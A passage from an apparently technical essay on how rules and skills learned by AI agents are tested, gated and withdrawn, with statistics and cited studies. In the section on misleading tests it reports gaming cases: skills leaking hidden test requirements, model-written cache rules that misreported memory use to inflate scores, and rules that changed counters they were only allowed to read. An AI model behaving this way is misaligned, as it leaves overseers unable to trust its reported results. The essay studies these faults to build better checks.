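A third group of runs can show whether the content of a rule matters. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes a placebo test in which agents get irrelevant skills of about the same length. This control is useful because Zhao and colleagues found that garbled rules sometimes worked as well as real ones.

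It also helps to check whether agents used the rule at all. In *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a skill, gives it to fresh agents and revises it after watching them fail. One planning skill contained sound instructions, but its short description didn't prompt agents to open it, and every attempt failed. After the writing agent changed only the description, agents opened the skill and succeeded in all five test runs. A tester who compared only scores would have rejected the original skill as useless.

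The gradient rule shows why the choice of test tasks matters. It raises the success rate of completed runs on the original mixture of learning rates, but it does harm at the low rate alone. A gate that tests only on the mixture would pass the rule and release it to agents it harms.

### Rules that work alone but not together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives an extreme example of skills that conflict. Each skill was a small block of numbers, learned by training, rather than written text, and the researchers placed it in front of a language model's input. One skill shifted a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328.

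Testing each skill alone would have admitted 70 of the 72 trained digit skills. But when models had to apply two of them in a single call, every pair interfered, and average accuracy was between 0.9% and 6.4%, depending on the model. When they applied the two skills one after the other in separate calls, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

The researchers also tested record-editing skills written as instructions with examples, and these did better. On the largest model, which had seven billion weights, 17 of 29 pairs of skills worked about as well in one call as in two, while ten still interfered with each other. Current agents run on much larger models, so they may well combine written skills more reliably.

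Conflicts between written skills can be harder to see. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) tested coding agents with one skill installed and then added a second, similar one. The share of runs that used the first skill fell by 19.9 percentage points, but the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Using the first skill less often is harmless if either skill does the job, but it could be dangerous if the first contains a safeguard that the tests don't cover, such as making a backup before deleting data.

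A store of 37 skills contains 666 pairs and about 137 billion possible subsets. Nobody can test every combination, so a gate has to test a selection.

### Varying the supposed cause

All these trials measure whether a rule helps on a particular set of tasks. To find out where else it will help, a tester has to change one factor at a time.

1. Fix the learning rate at the low value and keep all other settings the same.
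2. Train about 70 small models from different random starting points.
3. Let every run finish, including those that spike.
4. Compare the failure rates of runs with and without a spike.

About 14 of the 70 runs should spike. If the spiking runs failed 65% of the time, as in the pooled log, and the others 25%, the comparison would detect the difference in about 80% of such experiments. The test needs extra computing only to finish the 14 spiking runs, because the agent would have finished the other 56 anyway. The tester should then repeat the experiment at the high learning rate.

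Even with the learning rate ruled out as a confounder, an unrecorded factor, such as a batch of corrupted data, could still cause both spikes and failures. To learn whether spikes do damage, the tester could cap the size of the gradient in a randomly chosen half of the runs. If the capped runs fail as often as the others, preventing spikes does not prevent failures.

Changing the learning rate itself would be more informative. If the tester randomly assigned 12 runs to each learning rate, and the true failure rates were 75% and 25%, they would find a statistically significant difference about 80% of the time. So 24 runs would probably have been enough to find the real cause, fewer than the 40 the first agent had already used.

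An abort rule can be useful even if spikes cause nothing, as long as they predict failure well enough. Let f be the chance that a run fails after a spike, r the share of the run still to come, and s the chance that a fresh run succeeds. Aborting makes better use of computing only if

(1 − f) / r < s.

The left side is the number of successes from continuing per full run's worth of computing. Suppose spikes come a tenth of the way through a run, so r = 0.9.

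| Learning rate | Successes from continuing | Successes from a fresh run |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Mixed, as in the original log | 0.39 | 0.50 |

If all runs use the same learning rate, whether high or low, the agent should let the run continue. Aborting helps only when runs are split between the two rates, because a new run has an even chance of getting the low one. The first agent should have written "use the low learning rate".

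### A gate with three tiers

Shang and colleagues built a gate that combines most of the less demanding tests, but it doesn't vary the supposed cause of a rule's success. They designed it because an ungated collection of skills first improved their agent and then made it worse. Every new skill goes through the following steps.

1. The skill enters the Cold tier, where the system records it but the agent cannot see it.
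2. A program checks its format.
3. An agent attempts 14 held-out tasks with the existing skills, and again with the new one added. The skill passes if the success rate does not fall.
4. A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice.
5. A skill that passes all three checks, which the researchers call critics, moves to the Warm tier.
6. The system then builds a set of skills that work well together. It starts with an empty set, adds the Warm skill that seems to raise joint performance most, and continues until no remaining skill improves the result. It averages three replays of the held-out tasks for each measurement.
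7. The chosen skills enter the Hot tier, the only one that the agent sees when it works.

This procedure is called greedy selection because it takes the best next step each time without reconsidering earlier ones. It can miss two skills that help only as a pair, because neither will look worth adding first.

After five rounds, the gated agent solved 72% of the 50 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks from which the system had drawn its skills, compared with 50% for the ungated agent. The gated collection held 37 skills, about a fifth as many as the ungated one, and the gated agent used fewer tokens per attempt. The researchers also removed one part of the gate at a time.

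| Version of the gate | Tasks solved | Skills in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72% | 37 |
| No format check | 70% | 37 |
| No review by a language model | 68% | 40 |
| No joint selection | 64% | 58 |
| No single-skill trials | 62% | 45 |

The two parts that run tasks seem to matter most, which makes sense because only they produce new evidence. But the drops are one, two, four and five tasks out of 50. These totals can't establish Shang and colleagues' conclusion that each critic catches a largely different class of bad skills.

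On 25 tasks not used for learning or gating, the agent solved 44% with the gated skills and 32% with three hand-written ones. Four other backbone models also improved with the gated skills on those tasks, by 8 to 16 percentage points, including GPT-5.4, which rose from 44% to 56%. These results are encouraging, but each gain is only two to four tasks, and all five models attempted the same 25. On the 200 single-command tasks, the agent solved 69.0% with the gated skills and 65.5% with the ungated ones.

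The gated agent may have done better because its skills were better, because it had fewer of them, or both. Testing 37 skills picked at random from the ungated collection would help separate these explanations. If the random skills worked nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from having a shorter list.

Shang and colleagues say the gate takes little compute, and they count no model calls for the single-skill trials. But these trials do require model calls, because an agent calls its underlying model at every step of a task. If a round produces about 35 new skills, as in the ungated system, trying each one once on 14 tasks takes about 490 attempts, compared with 150 per round for the learning itself.

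### How many bad rules get through?

Fourteen tasks are very few for testing a rule. Suppose an agent attempts each task once with a new rule and once without it, and normally succeeds half the time. The table shows how often the rule would pass a test that requires the agent to do no worse with it than without it. The last column repeats the calculation for three attempts per task with the rule and three without it.

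| True effect of the rule | Passes with one attempt per task | Passes with three attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers success by 10 points | 37% | 21% |
| Lowers success by 5 points | 47% | 36% |
| No effect | 57% | 54% |
| Raises success by 5 points | 68% | 72% |

With one attempt per task, a rule that lowers success by five points passes the gate nearly half the time, and a rule that raises it by five points fails about a third of the time. The gate removes only slightly more bad rules than good ones.

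Greedy selection can also pick a useless skill by chance. With 42 attempts, the measured success rate typically differs from the true rate by about eight percentage points. If 15 Warm skills were all useless, the luckiest would look about 13 points better than it was, and the system would add it first.

The number of attempts that a reliable test needs follows from a standard formula. If the success rate is p₁ without the rule and p₂ with it, each arm needs about

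n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 50% to 40%, n is about 385. For a fall from 50% to 45%, it is about 1,560, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

Pairing reduces these numbers. If both arms use the same tasks, an easy task raises both scores and a hard one lowers both, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Only tasks with different results in the two arms provide information. If a share d of tasks have different results and the rule lowers success by Δ, the required number of tasks is about

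n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − Δ²) / Δ².

In the tests by Han and colleagues, about 31% of pairs had different results. With d = 0.31 and a ten-point fall, n drops from 385 to about 235. (They scored the share of tests passed and not simple success or failure, so this is only a rough guide.)

Repeating tasks can partly make up for having too few. Running each of 14 tasks 17 times in each arm gives 238 pairs, enough to detect a ten-point fall on those tasks, but not to show how the rule would affect others. If the effect varies a lot from task to task, testing 14 new tasks is far more informative than making 14 more attempts at the old ones.

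Zhang and Long did a similar calculation for a SkillsBench task attempted under 18 combinations of model and agent program. With three runs per arm in each combination, a skill would have to lower the success rate by more than about 24 points for a test to detect the harm 80% of the time. With ten runs, the figure is about 13 points. In their reanalysis of 7,554 runs, skills significantly improved results on 26 of 83 tasks and significantly worsened them on none. Some skills may still have done harm that was too small to detect with three runs.

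### When the test itself misleads

A gate can also look effective because someone used the same runs to choose the rules and measure the benefit. Zhang and Long examined a simple policy of skipping a skill if the agent already succeeded at least 80% of the time without it. In the recorded runs, this policy beat always loading the skill by 2.9 percentage points. But when they shuffled the labels showing which runs had used a skill, which removed any real effect, the policy still appeared to gain 4.5 points.

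The gain comes from luck. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time with or without a skill. The chance that three runs without it all succeed is 0.7³ ≈ 34%. When that happens, the policy skips the skill and is scored at 100%, although the agent's true success rate is still 70%. On average, this adds about 0.34 × 30 = 10 points on that task. When Zhang and Long tested the policy on runs it had not used for its decisions, the gain shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.12 points.

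A skill can also pass because it contains information about how the test works. In one SkillsBench task, the agent had to calculate a distance from earthquake data, and the scoring program accepted only answers within 0.01 km of a reference value. The usual formula for distances on a sphere gave 3,553 km and failed. The reference value, 3,878 km, came from a map projection whose name was in the skill but not in the task. On three tasks with similar hidden requirements, skills raised average scores by 74.6 points. Those tasks made up 4% of the comparisons but 18% of the total gain. Some of that gain would disappear if nobody checked the agent's work against the same hidden requirements.

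Generated code can distort the measurement used to test it. In the conference paper *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote rules for managing a cache, a small, fast store that has to discard old data to make room for new data. A simulator scored each rule by how often the cache held the data that a program requested. Several rules, including the one with the best score, reported using 16 bytes of extra memory per item but used up to 40. The simulator relied on the reported figure, so it let the cache hold more data than would fit, which raised those rules' scores.

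The best rule still beat a simple standard method after the researchers fixed the error. In another experiment, a coding agent produced ten rules, of which four changed internal counters they were only allowed to read, and one contained a serious memory error that testing never triggered.

These rules came from searches with few restrictions. Dwivedula and colleagues built Vulcan to prevent such faults. In Vulcan, the model writes only a small function that ranks options or calculates a value, and human-written code handles the memory and the counters. The function must be written in a restricted language that rules out memory errors and endless loops. These limits make the test harder to distort, but they don't ensure that the rule is good.

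SkillEvolver guards against a different fault, test content leaking into a skill. Zhang and colleagues had the writing agent practise on a variant of each task with different data and file names. They deleted the human-curated skill and blocked access to everything outside one working folder, so the agent could not open the test files. An auditor, a fresh session without the writer's reasoning or the test data, then made nine checks. Among other things, it looked for file names and values copied from the practice task and for scripts that agents never ran. The writer had to fix any serious fault before the skill could go forward.

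Agents using the finished skills scored 56.9% on 83 SkillsBench tasks, compared with 43.6% for human-curated skills and 29.9% for no skill. But the controls couldn't help when the practice task was misleading. In one case, an agent practised on a medical form and learned to fill in only the fields that the case description mentioned. The test used a legal form, on which some boxes needed an explicit "no" even if the description didn't mention the subject. Agents completed the legal form correctly in all four attempts without the skill, but failed all five attempts with it.

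The auditor saw only the medical form, and the rule was true for that form. A second round of practice on the same form made the rule firmer. Practice on two kinds of form might have revealed the missing condition, just as runs at two learning rates would reveal the condition missing from the gradient rule.

### Who should pay for the test?

Suppose a rule has a 10% chance of being wrong, a wrong rule costs each user five hours, and a proper test takes 40 hours. A single user expects to lose 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 hours by trusting the rule, so testing it makes no sense. If 200 users inherit the rule, their total expected loss is 100 hours, and the test is worth running. In general, testing pays if

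N × p × L > c,

where N is the number of users, p the chance that the rule is wrong, L the loss per user and c the cost of the test. With these numbers, the test pays once there are more than 80 users.

If 200 users split the testing, each would spend 0.2 hours to avoid an expected loss of 0.5 hours. But each would save more time if the others did the testing, which is the free riding in Rogers' model. A company that runs all 200 agents can order the test. In a public skill library, the platform could start with the skills that have the most users, since the same test prevents more harm when more people use the skill.

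The calculation assumes a perfect test. Suppose instead that the test catches 80% of wrong rules but also rejects 5% of good ones, and that a good rule saves each user an hour. The test prevents 80 hours of expected losses and loses 0.9 × 0.05 × 200 = 9 hours of expected benefit. After subtracting the 40 hours spent on testing, the users are still 31 hours better off.

A weak test can be worse than none. The 14-task trial with one attempt per task rejects about 53% of rules that lower success by five points and 32% of rules that raise it by five. At those rates, the 200 users would avoid 53 hours of losses but give up about 58 hours of benefit, even if the test took no time.

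### Paying agents to check one another

Research agents also have a reason not to check each other's results, since doing so leaves them less computing power for their own work. In *Agora*, where checking was voluntary, most of the contributions behind the winning method were not reproduced by any other account. Several proposals would reward agents for replicating each other's results.

*MACC* (2026) proposes a shared workspace for competing research agents that rewards both new results and successful reproductions. But if only successful reproductions count, an agent that finds an error earns nothing for reporting it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) avoids this by rewarding a reproduction, a decisive counterexample or a documented correction, all held to the same standard of evidence. A separate forecast would estimate which claims most need checking. The paper warns that such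 a market might favour small, easily tested claims over important ones that are hard to test.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests setting money aside for verification and offering a bounty to an independent laboratory that repeats the work. The main danger it identifies is collusion between the agents that produce results and those that audit them. An auditor that is paid whatever it finds also has little reason to look hard, so someone would have to check the auditors occasionally, perhaps by planting known errors.

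*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a working system with some 10,000 research agents. Groups of agents, called labs, submit proposals to compete for limited computing power. Some agents are sceptics, whose proposals to repeat or refute earlier work compete on the same terms as proposals for new research. Sceptics never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check, and the system records negative results as contributions.

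One lab in this system reported a small saving from building a large language model out of a smaller trained one, but could not settle whether to count the computing used to train the small model. A different lab, with no stake in the result, won funding to repeat the experiment with that training counted. It found an advantage more than twice as large and estimated that the method reached the same quality with about 30% less computing. Other labs also tested the claim and did not all agree, so the person in charge of the budget asked for proposals to settle it.

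Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared this arrangement with one in which replication is not rewarded, so it is unclear how much of the checking was due to the rewards. They also report a failure that no reward for replication would have prevented. An agent found another lab's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited its results.

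## How should wrong or outdated rules be found and withdrawn?

Some bad rules will pass any practical test, and a rule that was good on release can go out of date, so someone has to keep checking the rules agents already use. There are three reasons to withdraw a rule, and each requires different evidence.

| Reason to withdraw | Example | Evidence needed | Who should stop using the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
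| It was always wrong | "Abort the run if the gradient spikes" | Agents do better without it | Every agent |
| The world changed | A calendar's developers rename the "attendees" field "guests" | The tool no longer works as the rule assumes | Agents on the new version |
| The model no longer needs it | A guide to a file format that a newer model already knows | Agents succeed without it | Agents with that backbone model |

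Agents that use a rule may start to fail because the rule is out of date or because they are getting harder tasks, so a falling success rate isn't enough to identify the cause.

### Checking whether the world has changed

A program can often spot an outdated skill without running any tasks, by checking whether the version numbers and web addresses the skill relies on have changed. It should not raise an alarm for every change, because an outdated version number can break the procedure if it is in an installation command but is harmless in a comment. Checking the skill's format is not enough, because a skill can stay well-formed while tools and models change around it, as the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) points out.

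*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, a monitor for detecting outdated skills. A language model decides which details a skill depends on, and the monitor checks only those. Simple look-ups raised false alarms in 40% of cases where nothing relevant had changed, while SkillGuard raised none in 599 such cases. With the best model, it caught 76% of the known harmful changes. When it checked 49 real skills against live conditions, 86% of its alarms were correct on a conservative count. That figure is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the absence of false alarms in the 599 cases.

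The alarms also made repairs easier by identifying which assumption had failed. A model that was told this fixed the skill in one round 78% of the time, compared with 10% when it was told only that the skill was out of date. For simple substitutions, though, a fix counted if the new value appeared and the old one was gone, whether or not the skill then worked.

This approach only works if a rule's dependencies are listed with it. *MemShift* (2026) discusses three formats for moving memories between systems. All three record where a memory came from, but none records which versions of the underlying definitions it relied on. The gradient rule doesn't list any tool or version, so SkillGuard would have nothing to check.

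### Scoring rules by how often their users succeed

Many systems judge a rule by the results of agents that could see it. AutoRefine, for instance, scores each skill by its success rate and number of uses. The version that Wang and colleagues tested deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of skills every two rounds but keeps any skill used fewer than three times.

A rule's success rate depends on the tasks for which agents retrieve it. Here are two invented rules, each used 20 times.

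| | Harmful rule, used on easy tasks | Useful rule, used on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the rule | 95% | 10% |
| Success with the rule | 80% | 40% |
| Score: success rate × log(1 + uses) | 0.8 × log 21 ≈ 2.44 | 0.4 × log 21 ≈ 1.22 |

The harmful rule scores twice as high, so the system would delete the useful one first. The fixed quota is also a problem because it removes a fifth of the well-used skills whether all of them are good or half are bad.

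*SkillMentor* (2026) describes a system that instead deletes any skill whose success rate falls below 5%. That system would keep the useful rule, but it would also keep the harmful one and the gradient rule, at 60%.

Wang and colleagues compared AutoRefine with plain rule storage in six combinations of model and test environment. AutoRefine did better in one, tied in one and did worse in four, by 1 to 6 percentage points. With a third model, it did better in one environment and worse in two. These results don't prove that pruning made AutoRefine worse, because it also used a different method to write skills and searched for them with several differently worded queries.

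### Deleting past attempts

Xiong and colleagues tested deletion more directly, on their health-records, driving and network-attack agents, which store whole attempts instead of rules. One policy deleted attempts that the agent had rarely retrieved recently. Another deleted attempts that the agent had retrieved several times, if it had done badly on average on the tasks it retrieved them for. They also tested both policies together.

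| Who judges the attempts | What the agent deletes | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | Nothing | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| | Rarely used attempts | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| | Attempts with a poor record | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| | Both | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% |
| A comparison with the known answer | Nothing | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| | Rarely used attempts | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
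| | Attempts with a poor record | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| | Both | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |

Deleting stored attempts with a poor record helped on all three tasks when the agent could compare its work with the known answer. The deleted attempts tended to be poor guides. Their tasks looked like the new one, but the agent ended up doing something different. An agent in ordinary use seldom has the known answer. When a language model judged the work instead, the same policy helped slightly on one task and hurt on the other two, by almost eight points on network attacks. The judge also decided which attempts to store, so its errors could affect both storage and deletion.

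Deleting rarely used attempts from memory shrank it by 60–85% and lowered success by at most 1.5 points. This is a good way to save space, but how often an entry is used doesn't show whether it is correct. Deleting rules this way would keep a popular mistake and discard sound advice for a rare emergency.

### Running tasks without the rule

Usage scores leave out how often agents succeed without the rule. The rule's gain is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it. For the gradient rule at the low learning rate, the gain is 60% − 75% = −15 points, which is a good reason to withdraw it. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 150 runs with the rule and 150 without, far more than letting the spiking runs finish would require.

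A gain near zero is harder to interpret. If the model succeeds with or without the skill because it has absorbed what the skill teaches, the skill can be withdrawn, at least for that model. If the model fails both ways, it still needs help and the skill needs repair.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested AutoRefine, measured how often retirement rules confuse the two in *Beyond Gain*. They drew skills from a public collection and had a model write a task for each one that stated the goal but not the skill's know-how. They ran each task with and without its skill on four models, and scored each run by the share of relevant requirements it met.

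A high score without the skill can also mean that the task was too easy to need it. The researchers therefore trusted a task only if at least one other model gained more than ten points from the skill. Of the tasks on which the main model scored 80% or more without the skill, only 53% passed this check. Across tasks at all score levels, 844 skills remained.

In one study, a skill counted as absorbed if the model scored at least 70% both with and without it, and as uncovered if the model scored below 40% both ways. A good retirement rule removes absorbed skills and keeps uncovered ones.

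| Retire the skill if... | Absorbed skills removed | Uncovered skills removed |
|---|---|---|
| the gain is negative | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| the gain is zero or negative | 45.4% | 53.4% |
| the gain is within 10 points of zero | 61.3% | 57.5% |
| the score without the skill is at least 80% | 77.1% | 0% |

The perfect result in the last row follows from the definitions, because no score can be both above 80% and below 40%. A fairer check used skills with two tasks, and applied each retirement rule to one task and classified the skill by the other. In 29 such decisions about uncovered skills, the rule based on a near-zero gain wrongly retired 45%, compared with 14% for the rule based on the unaided score.

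A simple change to the gain rule worked at least as well as using the unaided score. When the researchers also required a score of at least 70% with the skill, the rule wrongly retired skills in two of 29 decisions (7%), compared with four for the unaided score. That difference is too small to show which works better. A rule based on gain should also check whether the agent succeeds.

Whether a skill should be retired also depends on the model. The verdicts for the four models conflicted on 37% of the skills, and 19–32% of the skills retired for one model still worked for another. Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore recommend hiding a skill only from the model for which it was retired and keeping it in the library. Testing on new tasks was again more useful than repeating the same task. Attempting three tasks once each led to the wrong verdict for an estimated 11.4% of skills, compared with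 16.1% for attempting one task three times.

In a final test, the researchers deleted retired skills from SkillsBench and reran its tasks. They removed the 18 skills chosen by the unaided score, and separately the 31 chosen by a pass-or-fail version of the gain rule. Neither removal had a detectable effect on the average score. However, for 28 of the 31, no run had met every requirement, with or without the skill. Removing every skill lowered the average by 19.1 points, so the benchmark could detect the loss of useful skills, but it gave no reason to prefer either retirement rule.

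A model's score without a skill shows whether the model needs that skill, but not whether a rule is wrong. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time without the gradient rule falls short of the 80% threshold, so the rule would stay in place even if it were wrong.

### Why deleting the rule is not enough

Deleting a wrong rule may not be enough, because other rules may already have inherited its error. Shang and colleagues tested this on their ungated collection of 179 skills. Removing the eight skills they had identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points that the agent had lost since round three (14%). When they also removed every skill derived from those eight, the agent recovered 6.7 points, a little over half the loss.

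Reloading a saved copy of the collection from round three would bring back the agent that scored 62%, because the model's weights never changed. Shang and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they conclude that no later cleanup can undo the rest of the damage. Saved copies are a simple safeguard, although reloading this one would also discard any good skills from the last two rounds.

The benefit of removing descendants is also uncertain. The 6.7-point gain amounts to about ten more successes in 150 attempts, and part of it may come from having a shorter list of skills.

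The model wrote new skills with the whole collection in view, so all 144 later skills count as descendants of a bad skill from round one. Deleting them would throw away most of what the agent had learned. It makes more sense to quarantine them by hiding them from agents until somebody has tested them.

### What a full withdrawal requires

A full withdrawal has six steps.

1. Find everything derived from the rule, using a log of which rules were in view when a model wrote each later one.
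2. Quarantine the rule and its descendants together.
3. Notify agents that have already loaded any of them.
4. Correct the trajectories that the rule distorted.
5. Retest the descendants, and rewrite those that can stand without the original rule.
6. Release the ones that pass, and keep a record of the others.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure much like steps 1, 2, 5 and 6. Six existing memory systems left 70–94% of the affected items in use after somebody had deleted, corrected or replaced the source. The new procedure left none, because it hides everything that the log links to the source. It then repaired and released 5–45% of the items it could try to repair, so agents lost the use of most of them.

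Withdrawing a rule fully depends on a complete log, because one missing link can hide everything further down the chain. When the researchers deleted 1% of the log's links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use. With 5% deleted, 61.8% stayed in use. These figures are close to what we would expect if finding a typical item required about 19 intact links in a row (1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17% and 1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%).

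*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends logging each search of the memory, the items it returned, their sources and status, and the claims, actions and later memories they fed into. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a system destroys these links when it merges old notes into a summary without recording which notes the summary came from. Even a complete log can't prove that a rule influenced anything, which is another reason to test a rule's descendants before deleting them.

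Deleting a rule from the store doesn't remove it from the context window of an agent that has already loaded it, or from that agent's private notes. The agent may also have acted on the rule. The system in *MemTX* (2026) reverses such actions where it can and logs those it can't, such as a refund that a customer has already received.

A withdrawn rule should stay on record in case withdrawing it was a mistake. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a memory system that keeps replaced entries, with their status and history, so that it can undo a wrong update. An admission gate could also use such a record to recognise an old error that has been reworded. The model that writes new rules should probably not see the record, because GPT-5.4 wrote worse puzzle rules when it could see its old ones.

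### Withdrawing the gradient rule

Suppose the log shows that two later rules came from "abort the run if the gradient spikes". One model read the trajectories of runs aborted under that rule and wrote "an early gradient spike means the run will not yield a usable model". Another model had the original rule in its context and wrote "use the low learning rate, because it prevents gradient spikes".

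The store hides all three rules and sends a message to every session that has loaded one, telling the agent to let spiking runs continue. Agents that saved a partly trained model can resume the runs they aborted. The system also relabels aborted runs from "failed" to "stopped by a rule" so that another model doesn't write the first descendant again.

A tester then trains 40 small models at the low learning rate and lets every run finish. About eight should spike, and about two of those should fail. The tester also trains 12 models at the high rate, of which about nine should fail.

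| Rule | Expected evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the run if the gradient spikes | Spiking runs at the low rate fail about 25% of the time, like the others | Withdraw |
| An early gradient spike means the run will not yield a usable model | About six spiking runs yield usable models | Withdraw |
| Use the low learning rate, because it prevents gradient spikes | About 25% of runs fail at the low rate and 75% at the high rate | Release without the reason |

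The second descendant is good advice, but the reason attached to it is wrong, because the spikes don't cause the failures. Deleting every descendant would have removed the most useful rule in the store.

Even a temporary quarantine of that rule could do more harm than the original error. An agent that goes back to the high learning rate can expect five successes in 20 runs instead of 15, a loss of ten, compared with the three lost to the abort rule. The tester should therefore compare the learning rates first, and it might be better to leave this rule visible in the store, with a warning, until the results are in.
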